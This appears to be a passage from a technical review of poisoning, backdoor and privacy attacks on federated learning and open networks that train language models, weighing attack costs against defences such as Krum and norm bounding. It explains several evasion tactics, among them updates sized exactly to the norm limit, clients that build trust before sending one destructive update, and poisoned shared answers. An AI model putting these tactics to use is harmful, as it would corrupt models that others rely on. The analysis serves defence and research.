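Filters and robust aggregation work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates stand out. Repair of the finished model works best when δ is small, because a weak backdoor disappears after a little training on clean data. If a filter stops everything above δ<sub>1</sub> and a repair removes everything below δ<sub>2</sub>, the attacker needs

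$$\delta_2\le\delta\le\delta_1$$

Suppose the filter stops updates more than 5 units away and the repair removes backdoors less than 2 units away. An attacker can then succeed between 2 and 5 units. A better repair that worked up to 5 units would close this gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes it completely.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and attackers who knew the server's rule and every honest update. To repair the model, the server fine-tuned it on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data and slightly less than an average client held. The table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each filter alone and with the repair. The last two columns give the results with the repair, at that number of attackers or at eight, the most they tried. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the averages,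 and Multi-Metrics scores updates using several distance measures at once.

| Filter | Attackers needed, filter alone | Attackers needed, with repair | Trigger rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

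The first three combinations are a clear improvement against a very strong attacker. But "unbroken" here means a trigger rate below 50%, and a backdoor that works on 35.5% of attempts could still be useful to someone who can try repeatedly. The defence also lowers accuracy. A model with no defence and one attacker reached 83.0%, between 3 and 8 points more than these three.

The theory fits filters that discard updates better than rules that shrink them. It implies that any of these defences removes a backdoor once δ is large enough, but norm bounding shortens an overlong update to the permitted length and keeps it. A single attacker who sent updates of exactly that length achieved a trigger rate of 90.5%. Longer updates in the same direction would have had the same effect, because norm bounding would have shortened them to that length. One distance also can't describe everything that matters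 about an update with millions of entries, so the conjecture rests mainly on the experiments.

### When backdoors are unstable or visible

Many of these results come from conditions that favour the attacker. Chen and colleagues built a test framework, TFLlib, to measure how backdoors perform when the server chooses clients at random, the clients' data are non-IID, and some devices are slow or lose their connection. They used 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious. The server selected ten per round and combined their updates using FedAvg without a filter. As they did for lost accuracy, they measured the average and the fluctuation of the trigger rate over the last tenth of training.

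Under idealised conditions, several attacks had trigger rates near 100% on many datasets. Under realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Purchase100, the shopping records used in earlier tests, DBA reached a high trigger rate at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would notice as easily as an untargeted attack. The trigger rate rose and fell as the share of malicious clients increased, so adding attackers didn't reliably help. Model replacement was largely ineffective on the same data.

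Other backdoors remained effective with little loss of accuracy. The edge-case attack worked consistently on Texas100, a set of hospital records, and the stronger attacks did the same on two text datasets, IMDB film reviews and AGNews articles. Several attacks kept high trigger rates on CIFAR-10, though some fluctuated widely.

Random selection explains part of the difference. A single malicious client among 100 takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds, and honest clients can weaken the backdoor in the other 450. Model replacement depends on scaling, which the realistic conditions exclude, so its poor results are less surprising. Chen and colleagues also leave out many of the attacks' settings, including the triggers and target labels, so some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with better tuning. The successes are therefore stronger evidence than the failures, and they show that some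 backdoors stay hidden under realistic conditions, even if many published ones would not.

### Narrow targeted attacks

A targeted attack needs no trigger if the attacker only wants errors on certain existing inputs. Baruch and colleagues also tried the narrowest version, making the model misclassify one training image. The model gave the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy under the robust rules was 95.3% or 95.4%, compared with 96.1% without an attack.

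In an attack aimed at one chosen image, CIFAR-10 accuracy under Krum fell from 59.6% to 54.4%. Misclassifying that image can't directly explain the fall, since it wasn't in the test set, and even one test image in 10,000 would account for only 0.01 percentage points. The fall must be a side effect of the malicious updates, of Krum itself or of both. An attack with a narrow goal may therefore still be accompanied by a drop in overall accuracy.

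Errors on a whole class are easier to find, because the operator can measure accuracy for each class separately. The operator will miss an error on a single image or one person's face unless they happen to test that input.

### Privacy attacks

A privacy attack may leave the global model unchanged. Inversion attacks try to reconstruct training data from updates or models, and inference attacks try to learn facts about the data, such as whether they include a certain person's record. The attacker can be the server itself, which can study what it receives while following the protocol exactly, so training is unaffected.

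The formula for softmax regression given earlier shows how an honest update can reveal data. If a client takes one training step of size η on a single image a, its update for the weights of class k is

$$u_k=-\eta\,(p_k-y_k)\,a$$

Each of these updates is a multiple of the image. The multiple is positive for the correct class, because p<sub>k</sub> − 1 is negative, and negative for all other classes. The server can therefore read the label from the signs and the image from the relative sizes of the numbers. Reconstruction is harder when the network is deeper or when training on many images for many steps mixes the images together.

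Filters and accuracy tests are useless against such an attacker, who sends no corrupted update. Protection has to limit what the attacker can see. Secure aggregation does this, but it also hides from the server the evidence that most filters use to find backdoors, so the server has to rely more on tests of the global model.

The table compares these threats with untargeted attacks and free-riding.

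| Threat | Goal | Effect on overall accuracy | Trace in the updates | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | More errors on ordinary inputs | A fall of a few points, or down to guessing | Obvious if crude; within the honest spread if well crafted | Ordinary held-out data and a reliable baseline |
| Backdoor | A chosen answer on inputs with a trigger or rare property | Often below one point, sometimes severe | Long if scaled; otherwise often close to honest updates | A search for triggers, or tests with the right trigger |
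| Targeted attack | Errors on chosen inputs or classes | At most the share of those inputs, plus side effects | Similar to a backdoor | Accuracy by class, or tests of the chosen inputs |
| Free-riding | The finished model without the work | Usually little; slower training | Zero, copied or artificially noisy updates | Signs that the client did no training |
| Privacy attack | Information about clients' data | None if the attacker only observes | None if the attacker only observes | Usually nothing in the updates or the accuracy |

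## How much damage is plausible in deployed systems

Many of the experiments described so far gave the attacker a tenth of the clients or more. To control any clients, a real attacker has to take over devices or join an organisation's training under false pretences. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, studied what an untargeted attacker could do with a realistic number of clients. They concluded that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with simple defences.

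### Limits on the attacker's share

The study assumes that an attacker can poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or control the updates of at most 0.01%. The second limit is lower because model poisoning requires breaking into each device. Both limits are rough orders of magnitude drawn from earlier surveys and expert discussions rather than from measurements.

The main argument for such low limits is cost. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would take 250 million phones. At the study's price of $25 for a cheap phone, that would cost $6.25 billion. Even 0.01% would take 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with those resources could use them for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

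Hijacked phones may be much cheaper than new ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assumed $1 per device, so 100,000 phones would cost $100,000 if they all had the app. The share of clients an attacker can buy on a given budget also depends on the size of the system. A thousand phones are 0.0001% of a billion clients but 10% of 10,000. The limits therefore suit an app like Gboard much better than a service with a few thousand users.

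### Results on three datasets

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and the Purchase shopping records with 5,000. The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging, from the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
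|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST. Model poisoning causes a loss of about 2 points instead of 10, and data poisoning causes a loss of about 5 instead of 2. Swapping the two attacks would not reconcile the numbers, and the paper does not explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because an operator could easily miss a loss of 2 points, whereas a loss of 10 would be serious for almost any product.

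The smallest shares are also hard to interpret. A share of 0.01% is about three clients on FEMNIST, but half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10. The experiment may have simulated how often the server would select an attacker in a larger population, but the paper does not say so.

Robust rules gave more consistent results. Under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, no attack within the assumed limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any dataset. In most settings, this was true even when the attacker had 1% of the clients. Norm bounding did about as well as the other two rules and takes much less computation than Multi-Krum.

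Data poisoning did little damage in the study even though each poisoned client trained on 20,000 or 50,000 examples, while an average honest client had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Since FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data, a server can weaken this attack by limiting how many examples count toward a client's weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum for a poisoned client. They report that within this limit, and at realistic shares of compromised clients, data poisoning has a negligible effect under the robust rules they tested.

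### How often the server selects an attacker

In cross-device training, the server's random selection keeps a small group of attackers out of most rounds. If a fraction M of a large population is compromised and the server selects n clients, the probability that a round includes at least one compromised client is

$$1-(1-M)^n$$

With 50 clients per round, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker-controlled client is about 0.5% if attackers control 0.01% of all clients, and about 5% if they control 0.1%. At the smaller share, attackers would wait an average of about 200 rounds for their first opportunity to submit a corrupted update.

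Production systems may select many more clients per round, up to about 5,000. The table shows how this changes the percentage of rounds that include an attacker.

| Clients per round | 0.01% compromised | 0.1% compromised | 1% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 39.5 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 39.4 | 99.3 |
| 5,000 | 39.3 | 99.3 | Over 99.9 |

Selecting more clients per round doesn't increase the attackers' average share of the updates, but it makes rounds without any attacker much rarer. How much this matters depends on whether the server limits the size of an update.

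### One unbounded update

Under plain averaging, an attacker can make the global model useless if the server selects one malicious client in a single round. Shejwalkar and colleagues attack this rule by multiplying the malicious update by an enormous number, such as 10<sup>20</sup>. Dividing the result by 50 clients makes no practical difference, and they note that no further learning takes place after that round.

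This seems to contradict the finding that plain averaging reaches high accuracy under attack. The explanation is that the study reports the best accuracy in any round. In the FEMNIST experiment, with 0.01% of clients compromised and 500 rounds, the probability that the server selects an attacker at least once is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50\times 500}\approx 92\%$$

In most such runs, the final model would probably be worthless, and the reported accuracy would come from a round before the first attack. The small loss in accuracy is therefore a fair estimate of the damage only if the operator notices the collapse and restores a saved model.

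Restoring the model also works only if attacks are rare. With 50 clients per round, the operator would have about 200 rounds between collapses to make progress, but with 5,000 clients per round and the same share of attackers, the model would collapse every two or three rounds.

Norm bounding changes the arithmetic. With a maximum length of τ, one malicious client can add a vector of length at most τ/n to the average. A round includes nM malicious clients on average, so over T rounds their combined push is at most about

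$$T\times nM\times\frac{\tau}{n}=TM\tau$$

The number of clients per round cancels out. This agrees with the experiments, in which that number had no noticeable effect except when model poisoning was used against plain averaging. In the FEMNIST example, the total at 0.01% is 500 × 0.0001 × τ = 0.05τ, a twentieth of the maximum length of a single update. At 0.1% it is 0.5τ, and at 20% it is 100τ.

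The bound grows with the number of rounds, so a very long attack could still matter. In the 5,000-round test described earlier, with 0.1% of clients compromised, the bound is 5τ, and accuracy under norm bounding fell slightly. But limiting the length of updates is still enough to prevent the attack that makes plain averaging so fragile.

### Research assumptions and real platforms in 2026

Chen and colleagues took up the same question in 2026 with TFLlib, the test framework that produced the backdoor results in the previous section. They argue that researchers still overstate the risk by fixing the number of attackers in each round and by giving them 20% to 50% of all clients. If a server picks ten of 100 clients at random and an attack needs at least four malicious ones, the attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of getting four in a given round.

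They also object to attacks that require the updates of honest clients, because an attacker who has to wait for the slowest client may miss the deadline for sending its own update.

One of their arguments understates the risk of a sustained attack. They calculate that if the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, an attack has only a 0.001% chance of lasting five consecutive rounds. That is correct for an attacker who controls a single client. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has a 67% chance of having at least one selected in a given round, and about a 13% chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds.

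Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% a practical share of malicious clients. Even 1% is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning, and for an app with a billion clients it would mean ten million phones. In a simulation with 100 clients, it is a single attacker. Both groups consider 20% too high for cross-device training, but neither has data on how many clients an attacker could really compromise.

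TFLlib includes several untargeted attacks, such as *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max, but the 2026 paper omits their results because they were incomplete. Its finding that idealised tests overstate the danger is therefore based on backdoor attacks. Random selection should weaken untargeted attacks too, as the calculation above shows, but the paper includes no measurements of this effect.

Eleven of the fourteen platforms it surveys list no protection against poisoning. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's platform and the academic project Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of protection to the complexity of the defences, the computation they require, and the extra infrastructure that some of them need.

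The survey is limited evidence about current services, because most of its references to the platforms date from 2017 to 2022 and some of the platforms only simulate federated learning. A company can also add its own checks to a platform that offers none. But the Chinese bank WeBank has used one of the platforms, FATE, which it developed, to assess the credit of small businesses. The survey lists only FedAvg for FATE, with no protection against poisoning. A bank that trains with a few known partners may reasonably rely on contracts instead.

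### Consortia and cheap accounts

A limit of 0.01% on dishonest clients cannot apply to a consortium of ten hospitals, where a single dishonest member is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Under plain averaging, that member could ruin the model in any round, and the honest members would never have a round without it in which to repair the damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo training. The members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. An outsider would have to break into a bank's systems and keep access for much of the training, whereas most large data breaches are brief and involve only the theft of information. A member who cheated would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinated poisoning is unrealistic when it requires breaching several well-protected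 organisations.

Neither paper tests these arguments about motives and security. Shejwalkar and colleagues did test data poisoning with 50 organisations, each of which trained on data from many users. The poisoned users had no significant effect, even under plain averaging, whether they were concentrated in a few organisations or spread evenly. The result may not hold for a consortium of five, where one organisation with bad data has ten times the weight.

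Contracts also don't protect against accidents. If a software error at one hospital multiplies its updates by a thousand, plain averaging passes the error on just as it would an attack. A norm limit is therefore worth having even among members who trust each other completely.

Cross-device services, by contrast, often know little about who is taking part. The 2021 study assumes that the provider can keep out fake accounts, and argues that a provider who can't should fix that before deploying federated learning. That is good advice, but a small service may not be able to follow it. If such a service had 10,000 genuine users and no device checks, an attacker would need only about 1,100 fake accounts to control 10% of its clients.

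Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could reach a large share of genuine devices too, since their attack needs no communication between infected phones. They cite Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware that spread in the real world. These precedents make silent infection plausible, but neither family tampered with federated learning, and the paper's attack on Gboard is hypothetical. Even without coordination, the malware would still have to infect the phones, stay hidden and keep up with changes to the app.

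### Open networks that train language models

The assumption that attackers are rare is weakest in networks that anyone can join. Several projects now train language models over the internet on strangers' computers. They exist to pool computing power, and their training data are usually public, so they are not federated learning in the strict sense. But many average updates from clients the operator doesn't control, which exposes them to the same attacks.

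Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe one way to manage such clients. Their system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in digital tokens. A validator can inspect every update and measures how much it improves the model on a random batch of text. In the notation used earlier, the score of client i is

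$$\text{score}_i=\ell(G)-\ell(G+\beta u_i)$$

where β is a small factor that reduces the noise in the measurement. This is close to the test in Zeno, but Gauntlet also uses the result to decide how much to pay each client.

The validator could fully test only five clients per round, and a client's score varied a lot from one round to the next. The validator therefore ranked the five clients against each other and used the rankings to update a long-term rating for each. The system averaged updates from the 15 clients with the best overall scores. Checks that needed less computation covered more clients and penalised those whose updates were late or malformed, or whose models were out of sync. Each failure multiplied part of the client's score by 0.75, so five in a row reduced that part to 24% of its original value.

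Gauntlet also has to detect free-riders, since every client can see the others' updates and could submit a copy. The validator assigns each client its own portion of the data and checks whether the client's update improves the model more on that portion than on other text. A copied update should show no such advantage.

Ratings can't stop a client that behaves well until it has joined the top 15 and then sends one huge update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that including such an update even once could disrupt the average, so they scale all updates to the same length before averaging, which limits each of the 15 clients to an equal share. This is reasonable when all clients train on similar text, because honest updates should then have similar lengths. With non-IID data, it would also discard real differences between clients.

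A subtler attacker could send updates that improve the model slightly less than they should, or that harm it in ways the validator's batches don't reveal. According to the paper, some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring. Payment gives selfish clients a reason to send useful updates, but a saboteur may be willing to give up the money.

The first public run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, and the model's benchmark results were close to those of a conventionally trained one. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion weights. At least 70 clients contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them after scaling those updates relative to the median length.

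One client therefore supplied about 6% of the average, or 600 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a model poisoner in total. Joining was expensive, however, because each client was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. Open participation evidently didn't prevent a good result, but we can't judge from this run how well the defences work unless someone seriously attacked it. The seven or eight unused updates per round aren't evidence of attacks, because the system deliberately keeps more clients active than it needs.

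*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor system, in which validators continually measure each participant's work and pay in proportion. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that puts more emphasis on screening participants before they join. It trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days, with 330 contributing machines that came and went. An admission service checks that each machine runs unmodified software and issues it a temporary credential, which the operator can decline to renew. Only the operator's own machines calculate the averages. The protection depends heavily on the software check, since a machine that passed it with altered code could send false results.

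Agora and IOTA also split the model's layers among participants, who pass intermediate results to one another during training. Attackers can corrupt these results as well as the updates, and a filter that examines only updates would miss the corrupted results. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested both kinds of attack with a quarter of the workers malicious at each stage, and found corrupted intermediate results as threatening as corrupted gradients. Noise that barely mattered in the gradients could severely disrupt training when added to the intermediate results.

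Some networks exchange text instead of updates. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025, *Hail to the Thief*) studied reinforcement learning in which participants share a model's answers to maths and coding problems and then train on them. Malicious participants who shared poisoned answers achieved success rates of up to 100% within 50 training steps. Two defences stopped every attack except one that used correct but needlessly long answers. Accuracy tests would not reveal that damage, but the model would be slower and more expensive to run.

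### Evidence of real attacks

There seems to be no public report of an untargeted attack on a deployed federated learning system. Zhang and colleagues name Gboard, Siri and WeBank's credit ratings as real applications, but the evidence that attacks work comes from simulations. The attacks in *SENTINEL* and *Hail to the Thief* were experiments too.

The nearest thing to field evidence is Lidin and colleagues' (2025) remark that, in practice, scaling updates to equal length in Gauntlet greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine clients. They don't describe what those clients did or whether they meant harm, and a client with a badly configured computer would also count as Byzantine. Some newer networks have even less field experience. *MAGNET* (2026) reports that its system of rewards and penalties had passed software tests but had not yet faced hostile participants on a public network.

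The lack of reported attacks fits the view that they take substantial resources and gain the attacker little, but it is weak evidence that they never happen. An operator without a reliable baseline could miss a small loss of accuracy, and a company that found an attack would have little reason to announce it. Even a crude attack might never become public, because the operator could restore an earlier model before any user received the damaged one.
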